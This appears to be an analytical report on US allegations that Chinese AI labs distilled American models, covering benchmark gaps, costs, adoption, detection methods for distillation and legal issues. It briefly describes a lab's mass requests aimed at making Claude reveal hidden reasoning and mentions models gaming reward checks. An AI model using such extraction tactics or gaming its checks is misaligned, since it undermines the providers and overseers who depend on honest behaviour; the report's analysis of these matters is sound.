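Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so its scores are more useful for comparing companies than the companies' own results. The index combines nine tests, including professional work, command-line tasks, graduate-level science and questions about long documents, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. It measures a model's performance at its best settings and doesn't account for its licence or number of users.

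In June, GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models with a score of 51, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and MiniMax's M3 tied at 44, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August.

The two companies were probably about level, despite Z.AI's apparent three-point lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of its price. This must be Kimi K3, because its $15 price is exactly 30 per cent of Fable 5's $50, while GLM-5.3's $4.40 is only 9 per cent. K3 had been three points behind Fable 5 in July, so the scores had since shifted slightly.

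On 1 September, the four highest-scoring models on the index were closed, and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the top model.

### Openness

All six companies publish their models' parameters, but none of the models in the table is open source in the stricter sense. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Lambert classes DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as open-weight only. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. If the six companies published their training data, outsiders could search it for text written by American models.

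In 2026, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI put stricter licence terms on their newest large models than on earlier ones. All three sell access to their own models, which gives them a commercial reason for the stricter terms. Alibaba became more open when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4.1-Flash.

A researcher can study any of the six models. A small start-up can build a product on Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, but a business may need MiniMax's permission to build one on M3. A large cloud company would find Step 3.7 Flash the simplest to sell, though it is among the smallest models in the table.

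### Adoption

Hugging Face counts how often people download each model and how many modified versions, or derivatives, they upload. Download counts favour small models that run on one computer, and they don't show whether anyone used the model. A cloud company might download Kimi K3 once and serve thousands of customers with it. The count for R1 is therefore good evidence of interest in DeepSeek in 2025 but weak evidence about V4-Pro.

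Derivatives are better evidence that developers find a model worth building on. Counts of derivatives also favour small models, which cost less to retrain. This helps Alibaba because it releases Qwen in many sizes. DeepSeek built several of the smaller versions of R1 on Qwen models.

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to more than 400 models through one connection, measures use more directly. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was in OpenRouter's top ten within two weeks of the model's release. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they try new ones sooner than most businesses do. Its figures also leave out companies that buy directly from a developer or run their own copies.

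Z.AI also released GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter under the name "Ox Alpha", and the model became popular before Z.AI confirmed that it was the developer, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Those early users can't have chosen the model for its brand, but free access may have attracted them, since developers often let people try anonymous models free of charge.

The number of companies that host a model is another sign of demand. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis showed 29 listings from hosting services for GLM-5.3, 26 for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, 18 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and 10 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, had one listing, from Mistral itself. The Kimi model scored highest of the five but had fewer listings than GLM-5.3 or V4.1-Flash, perhaps because it is large and expensive to run.

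Attention to open models is concentrated on a few developers. A timeline in Lambert's lecture lists eleven key open-weight models from December 2024 to August 2026. All the accused companies except StepFun appear on it, and together they made ten of the models. The other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The timeline is one researcher's selection, but it fits with Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, which calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated".

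### Price per token and cost per task

In July 2026 Gordon compared what developers charged for a million output tokens. The table also shows what Artificial Analysis (2026) paid on average for each task in its index that month.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Fable 5 costs | Cost per index task | Fable 5 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | – | $2.75 | – |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 3.3 times as much | $0.94 | 2.9 times as much |
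| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 11 times as much | $0.32 | 8.6 times as much |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | 57 times as much | – | – |

The Chinese companies differ from one another as much as they do from Anthropic. Kimi K3 cost 17 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4.

The gap narrows when one looks at tasks because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. A customer pays

cost of a task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price,

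and a model that reasons at length uses more output tokens. GLM-5.3 wrote 170 million tokens to complete the index, against a median of 72 million for comparable models. At $4.40 per million, that output cost $748, where the median amount would have cost $317. The whole evaluation cost $1,238.50, so about 40 per cent of the bill was for text the model read. In agentic work, a model may reread a long history at every step, and the price of output tokens doesn't reflect that at all.

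Z.AI charges the same output price for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but the average task cost $0.32 with GLM-5.2 in July and $0.68 with GLM-5.3 in August. Small changes to the index may account for some of the difference, but clearly not all of it.

Some American models were competitive on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task, 10 cents more than Kimi K3, and scored two points higher. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21, a third less than GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found mixed results when it compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

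Even the cost per task is an average over attempts, including failed ones. Suppose GLM-5.2 succeeds half the time at some job and Fable 5 succeeds four times out of five. If a program can check the results for almost nothing, each finished job costs $0.32 / 0.5 = $0.64 with GLM-5.2 and $2.75 / 0.8 = $3.44 with Fable 5. But if an engineer has to spend $5 worth of time checking every attempt, the costs become

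($0.32 + $5) / 0.5 = $10.64 and ($2.75 + $5) / 0.8 = $9.69,

and Fable 5 is the cheaper choice. Inexpensive models therefore have the biggest advantage in work that is easy to check or that they rarely get wrong.

A company can also avoid the developer's prices by running a downloaded model itself. Gordon points out that it then has to rent or buy the chips and employ people who know how to use them. This therefore makes sense mainly for companies that would use the model heavily and steadily.

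### How far behind the best closed models

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. An open-weight model is three months behind if a closed model first reached the same score three months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

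Such figures depend on the start and end dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 exactly 177 days before 3 December, so Raschka seems to have counted up to the day of writing. With that method, the gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was already out in November, so it would have been less than three months behind at its release. Analysts also have to choose between a model's launch and the publication of its parameters, which were 11 days apart for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

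The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at four months between January and May 2026. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September, according to Mozilla.

Mozilla got a similar answer, 4.4 months, from measurements of how long a task a model can handle. The research organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means they could handle tasks

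2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long.

When the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open model could manage one of about seven hours. A gap this size may not matter much to anyone whose tasks take an hour or two.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives less flattering estimates. In an evaluation published in May, it placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

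CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which tasks each model solves. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91 per cent chance if it scored 400 points higher.

Analysts using other tests have reached very different conclusions about the same models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's scores, matches DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gap of only 2.2 months, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a gap of 3.4 months.

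Private tests explain part of the disagreement. Companies can train for public tests, deliberately or not, because the questions and often the answers are on the web. CAISI wrote a private test, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. According to the table in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software (75.3 against 81.0), and 36 points behind on PortBench (41.7 against 78.0).

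Familiarity with the public test is one possible explanation. Another is that PortBench tests something GLM-5.2 is bad at, or leaves more room for strong models to pull ahead. But *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A business choosing a model for its own unpublished code should probably give the private results more weight.

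CAISI is part of the US government, which accuses these companies, and outsiders can't check its private test questions. But it doesn't seem to have tried to make GLM-5.2 look bad. It ran the downloaded model on its own servers with the settings Z.AI recommends, and reproduced some of Z.AI's published results to check for errors. For mathematics it used an instruction supplied by Z.AI, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

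Updating a benchmark can also change the measured gap. In April, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to the firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By June the gap had grown from 8 points to 11, with scores of 44 and 55, because the firm had revised its index. Revisions are necessary because old tests become too easy to tell good models apart, but they make it hard to follow the gap over several years. SemiAnalysis tried to solve this problem by using different tests for each era and scoring every model relative to the era's best. It concluded that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead matched V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus and put the gap at nearly ten months.

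### Larger gaps in cybersecurity and vision

A model with a good overall score can still be weak in particular fields. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks but was still six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of furniture being assembled.

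Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a somewhat smaller cyber gap earlier in the year. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI thought GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2.

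The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

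These differences are much larger than would be expected from K3's three-point deficit on the general index. This is partly because the evaluators switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers can't fully use. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Comparing open models with the best closed model on sale will usually produce a smaller gap.

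CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and published its results on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### American companies that use these models

Several American companies were using Moonshot's Kimi models before the White House accused it of copying. Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for "lower-level work", according to its chief technology officer, Andy Fang. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on output from Kimi K2.5.

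These companies depend on Moonshot to different degrees. DoorDash could probably move its simpler tasks to another cheap model after some testing. Cursor would have more to redo, because it used Kimi in making a product it sells. Thinking Machines already has its data and doesn't need Kimi to keep running Inkling. Moonshot could still keep later versions closed or tighten their licences, as it did with K3.

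American hosting companies also have a business interest in Chinese models. Artificial Analysis's November list shows Databricks offering Kimi K3.1 Pro, Baseten offering DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and Modal and SambaNova offering GLM-5.3. A business can use a Chinese model through one of these services without sending its data to the Chinese developer. In June, Microsoft was considering adding Chinese models to its platforms, according to ChinaTechNews.

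### Rivals the agencies did not name

Chinese companies outside the six also have strong open-weight models. In April 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 for first place among open models on Artificial Analysis's index, two points ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

By November Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 32 instead of 60.

| Open-weight model (November 2026) | Developer | Score | Total parameters |
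|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | 2.8 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | 552 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 32 | 753 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 31 | 594 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | 1 trillion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI (China) | 30 | 560 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 | 1.1 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 20 | 27 billion |

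This ranking leaves out MiniMax and StepFun and includes a small Qwen model instead of Qwen3.8-Max, so it doesn't fully compare the six companies. Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, also have no models among the leaders. ByteDance has concentrated on the closed models behind its Doubao chatbot. Tencent publishes some models of its own but has also backed DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, so it can gain from open-weight AI without having the best model.

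Moonshot was 13 points ahead of DeepSeek, while DeepSeek, Z.AI, Thinking Machines, Xiaomi and InclusionAI were within 3 points of one another. Raschka's figure of about three months behind the closed frontier therefore applies to Moonshot and is too favourable for the other Chinese developers on the list. Thinking Machines, an American company, had already nearly caught up with DeepSeek and Z.AI, although it had used Kimi's outputs for its first model. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, was still 84 days further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro.

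## Is copying the core of how these companies build models?

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' work on models "but the critical core of it". The NSA, CISA and FBI base this claim on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns.

Scale alone can't show this. A company could send American models a hundred million requests and learn little from the answers, or send half a million well-chosen ones and learn a lot. For the agencies to be right, three things have to be true:

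1. The requests came from these companies.
2. The companies trained their models on the answers.
3. That training accounts for much of what the models can do.

The last of these needs a definition, because you can't tell where a model got an ability just by looking at the model. A reasonable test is how much worse or later the models would have been if the companies had never seen an American model's answers. Even a small ingredient could be critical on that test if the companies had no substitute for it.

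### Who sent the requests

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It has described in general terms how it traced the requests but has not released the underlying records.

Anthropic gave more evidence for a network of fake dating apps in the same September report, listing web domains, a server address and the names of the apps, which other investigators can look up. It gave no such list for any of the distillation cases. It may have a good reason, since the details would tell the companies what to hide next time, but the public has to trust Anthropic's matching. Even SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank that treats the campaigns as a serious threat, describes the counts as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

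The evidence also varies by company. It is strongest for DeepSeek and Moonshot, because Anthropic says it received requests that customers had addressed to those companies' models. For Alibaba, the repeated instruction shows that someone was collecting reasoning but doesn't identify them. Anthropic blames "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which could include contractors as well as Alibaba's own staff. For StepFun, the only public basis for the accusation is the agencies' own statement.

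China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) but offered no other explanation for the traffic. Most of the requests probably came from the companies Anthropic named, or from people working for them, though the exact counts are less certain.

### What the companies did with the answers

The accusers describe several uses of American models, and only some of them are training.

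| Use of the American model | What the company's own model gets from it | Companies accused of it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reasoning or answers to imitate | training examples | all six |
| Grading answers or filtering data | rewards, or a better choice of examples | DeepSeek, Z.AI |
| Building practice tasks and tests | material for reinforcement learning | Alibaba, Z.AI |
| Helping staff with code and research | nothing directly, but the engineers work faster | Alibaba, MiniMax |
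| Answering the company's customers | nothing, unless the company saves the answers | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

Anthropic doesn't break down its counts by use, except to say that most of Z.AI's exchanges in June were for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent over twelve thousand requests just to find out which ways of asking would make Claude reveal its reasoning, and the vast majority failed.

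That experiment is good evidence of intent to train, because a company that only wanted a coding assistant would have no reason to run it. But it also shows why the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data they produced. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Nathan Lambert says most distillation uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. A lab can use many tokens this way and get only a few that are good enough to train on.

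Token counts err in the other direction for grading, making it look trivial. A grade may be a single digit, but thousands of grades can steer a whole round of reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that most leading labs now use distillation to merge their own specialist models into one. The companies' mentions of the technique therefore don't show whether copying is core to how they build models.

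At least the four companies that Anthropic accuses of extracting Claude's reasoning probably trained on some of it. There is no public evidence of how much they kept.

### A small share of the text

The amounts look very different depending on which stage of training one compares them with.

| Text | Tokens | As a share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 | 14.8 trillion | 100% |
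| StepFun's first fine-tuning set for Step 3.5 Flash | 7.23 billion | 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model | 20 billion | 0.14% |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges disclosed in February 2026 (Interconnects' estimate) | 150–400 billion | 1–2.7% |
| Alibaba's exchanges from May to July 2026, if they averaged 1,000 tokens | 151 billion | 1% |

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, got the estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The estimated amount of data would be 7.5 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set, and Lambert thinks that much could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

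The estimate may be much too high if the exchanges came from agentic work, in which a model rereads the whole history at each step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The finished record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

about 50 times as many. Each exchange averages more than 50,000 tokens, of which only 1,000 are new.

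On any of these estimates, copied text could have made almost no difference to pre-training. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But post-training took only about 0.2 per cent of V3's chip hours, and R1's last round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, so copied answers could have mattered a great deal there.

### How much a student gains from a teacher

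DeepSeek itself published one of the most useful experiments, in the first version of its R1 paper in January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on examples generated by R1. The first copy scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the second scored 72.6 per cent. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's output worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

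Student models can improve with far fewer examples. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on about 1,000 answers each. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 39.8 to 53.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after learning from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. When it learned from a Llama model that gave no separate reasoning, it reached only about 43 per cent. The teachers differed in other ways too, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

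These results slightly overstate how well distillation works. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models but kept only the 19 that improved, because they wanted to study successful cases.

How much copying helps also depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained a small model on reasoning from Claude, GPT and Gemini. The model improved greatly on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, but on the harder MATH test it did little better than one trained only on the answers.

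None of this shows how much a frontier-sized model would gain. A 3-billion-parameter model can learn far more from a much larger one than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could from the models they allegedly copied, because they were already close to those models in ability. A model that is already strong gains less from ordinary examples, though it might still benefit from learning from a model that is better at a particular skill.

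The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that open projects such as Olmo have struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller model often works better as a teacher. He also wrote in February that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse.

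Anthropic has run experiments closer to the real case. It says distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with "fewer exchanges than those harvested in the campaigns described here". If this holds for strong students, it is important evidence for the agencies' view. But Anthropic didn't say which student it used, how much the student improved or how many exchanges that took. The campaigns in its report range from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so "fewer" gives little idea of the number.

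### Looking for one model in another

Anyone can download the six companies' models and look for signs that they learned from an American model. The simplest way is to compare how the models behave. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that the reasoning version of Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tool use and phrasing more closely than any other non-Anthropic model in the study. Its tool use was 82.7 per cent similar to Claude's, a higher similarity than between some pairs of Claude models. On one component of that measure, Kimi and Claude scored 0.661, compared with 0.196 for GPT-5 and Claude.

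The similarity persisted on tasks that both models failed. This is stronger evidence of copying than similarity on tasks they solved, because two models may find the same right answer independently, but there are many ways to get a problem wrong. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models Moonshot allegedly used. Still, two developers who train on similar public material with similar tools might produce models that behave alike.

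*Frontier models need only one text* found that the prose of some Chinese models resembles that of American ones. In its tests, leading American models guessed which lab's model had written a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the eight other labs, the guessing models were right at most 35 per cent of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and the Qwen3.8 models' writing for GPT's.

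The Qwen result counts against treating writing style as proof of copying. Alibaba allegedly took far more from Claude than any other company did, yet its models don't write like Claude. Alibaba may have used Claude for reasoning and code and got its prose from somewhere else. Or the guessers may not have been familiar with the lab and just named the famous one whose style seemed closest.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, developed a more direct test. It measures how well the suspected student predicts a possible teacher's text, and compares this with an earlier model from the same family:

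score = earlier model's average error − student's average error.

Suppose that on Claude's text the earlier model's error is 1.4 and the student's is 0.9, which gives a score of 0.5. On Gemini's text the errors are 1.3 and 1.0, which gives a score of 0.3, so Claude is more likely to be the teacher. The subtraction matters because some models' text is easy for any model to predict.

The test picked R1 from ten candidate teachers for all seven real models known to have learned from it. It failed on all seven when given only R1's final answers, without the reasoning. This seriously limits its use by outsiders, because Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning. The test is also much better at choosing among candidate teachers than at deciding whether a model had a teacher at all. The yes-or-no version was right only 60.5 per cent of the time for a kind of teacher not used to calibrate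 it.

The test ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek's R1. R1 also handled unusual characters common in o1's writing in a way that suggested exposure to it. If the o1 result held up, it would be hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's statement that R1 did not learn from OpenAI's reasoning examples. It would also add a teacher to those the agencies listed for DeepSeek.

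But Rawat and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and their result for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B shows why. The test ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as its most likely teachers. The researchers had no suitable earlier OpenAI model for comparison, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is very old by AI standards. The comparison for R1 has a milder version of the same problem because it relied on an older and much smaller DeepSeek model.

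Better tests are possible. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some models on a teacher model's reasoning and others without it, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. Their test caught every distilled model with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but they tried only one small teacher and one type of student model. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider can subtly adjust its model's choice of words so that any student trained on the text carries a detectable mark.

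Anthropic is much better placed than outsiders to look for such traces because it has Claude's full reasoning. It can also download the models it complains about, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it could test them and publish the results without revealing anything about how it identifies accounts. It reported no such test in September.

### Do the heaviest users have the best models?

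If copying were the main source of the companies' progress, those that copied more should have better models, other things being equal. Anthropic's September counts allow a rough check for four of the six. The last column shows what the average would be if a company had sent nothing outside the days Anthropic counted.

| Company | Exchanges | Days counted | Average per day | Average over all 92 days from May to July |
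|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | 92 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 | 0.86 million | 0.13 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | 92 | 0.25 million | 0.25 million |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 | 0.2 million | 0.04 million |

A company's request volume doesn't predict how capable its models are. Z.AI and Moonshot had the most capable models of the six in September but sent the fewest requests per day. Alibaba sent about eight times as many per day as Z.AI.

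This is weak evidence against the agencies, though, partly because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's rate is more than three times Moonshot's on the days Anthropic counted, but about half of Moonshot's over the full three months. Short periods may also catch a company at its busiest. Z.AI made over 3 million of its 3.4 million exchanges in ten days, or about 300,000 a day, and averaged about 60,000 a day on the other seven.

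The counts have other gaps. They cover only Claude and only what Anthropic detected, so they understate copying by a company that relied on GPT or Gemini or hid its activity well. Some of the exchanges came too late to help the models whose quality can be measured, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A company that has fallen behind also has more reason to copy, so heavy copying could be associated with weaker models even if copying helps. Four companies are too few to separate these effects.

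Progress over time is a slightly better test, because the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". SCSP's plot of Epoch AI's general index shows that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say several of the companies were copying American models that year. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

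Most of the catching up therefore seems to have happened before most of the alleged copying. But the campaigns may have started earlier than the agencies know, and the gap jumps whenever somebody releases a new model. SCSP cautions that such data can't show how much of the gains came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

### Useful shortcut or critical core?

The best argument against the agencies is that the most important part of post-training has changed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that copied reasoning mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements then come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The hard parts are building varied practice tasks, checking the results reliably and keeping the model from gaming the checks. DeepSeek had already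 shown with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without any examples to start from, though less efficiently.

The post also points out that American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for solutions written by human experts. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but querying Claude is much cheaper. On this view, losing access to Claude would raise their costs without stopping their progress. The author is not neutral, since Zyphra also prefers learning from models to paying people, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

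Lambert similarly thinks that distillation helps but is not "a crucial factor" in the Chinese labs' post-training, and that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows. An American example also supports treating a teacher's answers as a starting point rather than the core of a model. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling independently and used Kimi K2.5's output to begin its fine-tuning.

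The companies' shortage of chips also suggests that copying is not their main method. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek significantly delayed V4 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. The chip problem would not have delayed DeepSeek so badly if it relied mainly on copying answers, because fine-tuning on copied answers takes very little computation.

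The agencies could make a stronger case than they do. Lambert concedes that distillation is most useful when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and that it can help the lab catch up much faster there. Because the frontier keeps moving into new fields, a company that needs an American model's answers to get started in each one would depend on them permanently, even if it used only a small amount of text. It could do excellent engineering of its own and still never be the first to build a model with a new skill.

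Anthropic's September allegations also weaken the argument about reinforcement learning. If Alibaba and Z.AI used Claude to help build practice tasks, and Z.AI used it to grade answers, then American models were contributing to work that is supposed to be the companies' own. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that distillation was moving into reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert replied that the labs could not afford to use a model like Fable 5 for this and that the numbers of samples were very small. He seems to have written this before Anthropic published its September counts, which are far larger. Z.AI also allegedly did some of its grading with an older Opus model rather than Fable.

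Even so, copying can be useful at several stages without being the core of how the companies build models. Just Security, which takes the threat seriously, argues only that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The public evidence supports that claim reasonably well. It doesn't show that the models would have been much worse without American answers, and the companies' heavy spending on pre-training and reinforcement learning makes it unlikely that copying was the main source of their abilities. The agencies may have secret evidence about how the companies trained their models, but the reason they give for their claim is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

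The best test of whether copying is the core would be to cut off the companies' access to American models. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access would set the labs back only temporarily, hurting independent labs such as Moonshot most and large technology companies with plenty of their own data least. If copying is the core, and the safeguards Anthropic announced in October work as well as it says, the six should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to show this, because Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before the safeguards arrived.

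## Whether the alleged copying broke the law, and what followed

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI mainly accuse the Chinese companies of breach of contract. They write that the companies gained unauthorised access to American models, "consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Breach of contract is a civil matter, so the other party has to bring the case itself.

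No American AI company appears to have sued any of the six over distillation by early December 2026. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies chose to lobby instead because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That is only part of the explanation, because a court doesn't need a definition of distillation to decide whether someone broke a contract or lied about who they were.

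### Broken terms, false names and banned accounts

Breach of contract looks like the easiest claim. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude, and Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies. It would have to show that the lab, or someone acting for it, accepted those terms and broke them, which is plausible if the lab's employees opened the accounts. But a lab that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and Anthropic would have to argue that the lab knowingly got the reseller to break its contract with Anthropic. A lab that downloaded Claude conversations someone else had posted would be even harder to sue.

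Anthropic would also have to prove how much money it lost. It lost little on tokens that a customer paid for in full, so most of its claim would be for business it later lost to improved Kimi or Qwen models. To recover that money, it would need to show how much of the improvement came from Claude, and that cannot be shown from the public evidence.

Copyright law could also prevent Anthropic from enforcing its terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, because federal copyright law took precedence. Anthropic is in a similar position, since its commercial terms give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers. It could reply that it is enforcing a ban on building competing products, not a ban on copying text.

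Fraud requires a lie told to obtain money or property. Anthropic says the accounts used false identities, and the lie mattered because Anthropic would have turned these customers away. The Supreme Court helped prosecutors in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), when it held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to cause a financial loss. But in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), it had held that the federal wire fraud law protects only traditional kinds of property, which don't include the right to information needed to make a business decision. Prosecutors would therefore have to persuade a court that Claude's answers, or the computing time behind them, are property.

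The case would be much simpler if it involved stolen payment cards or access keys, because somebody would plainly have lost money. But if a reseller had used them, prosecutors would have to show that the lab knew about it.

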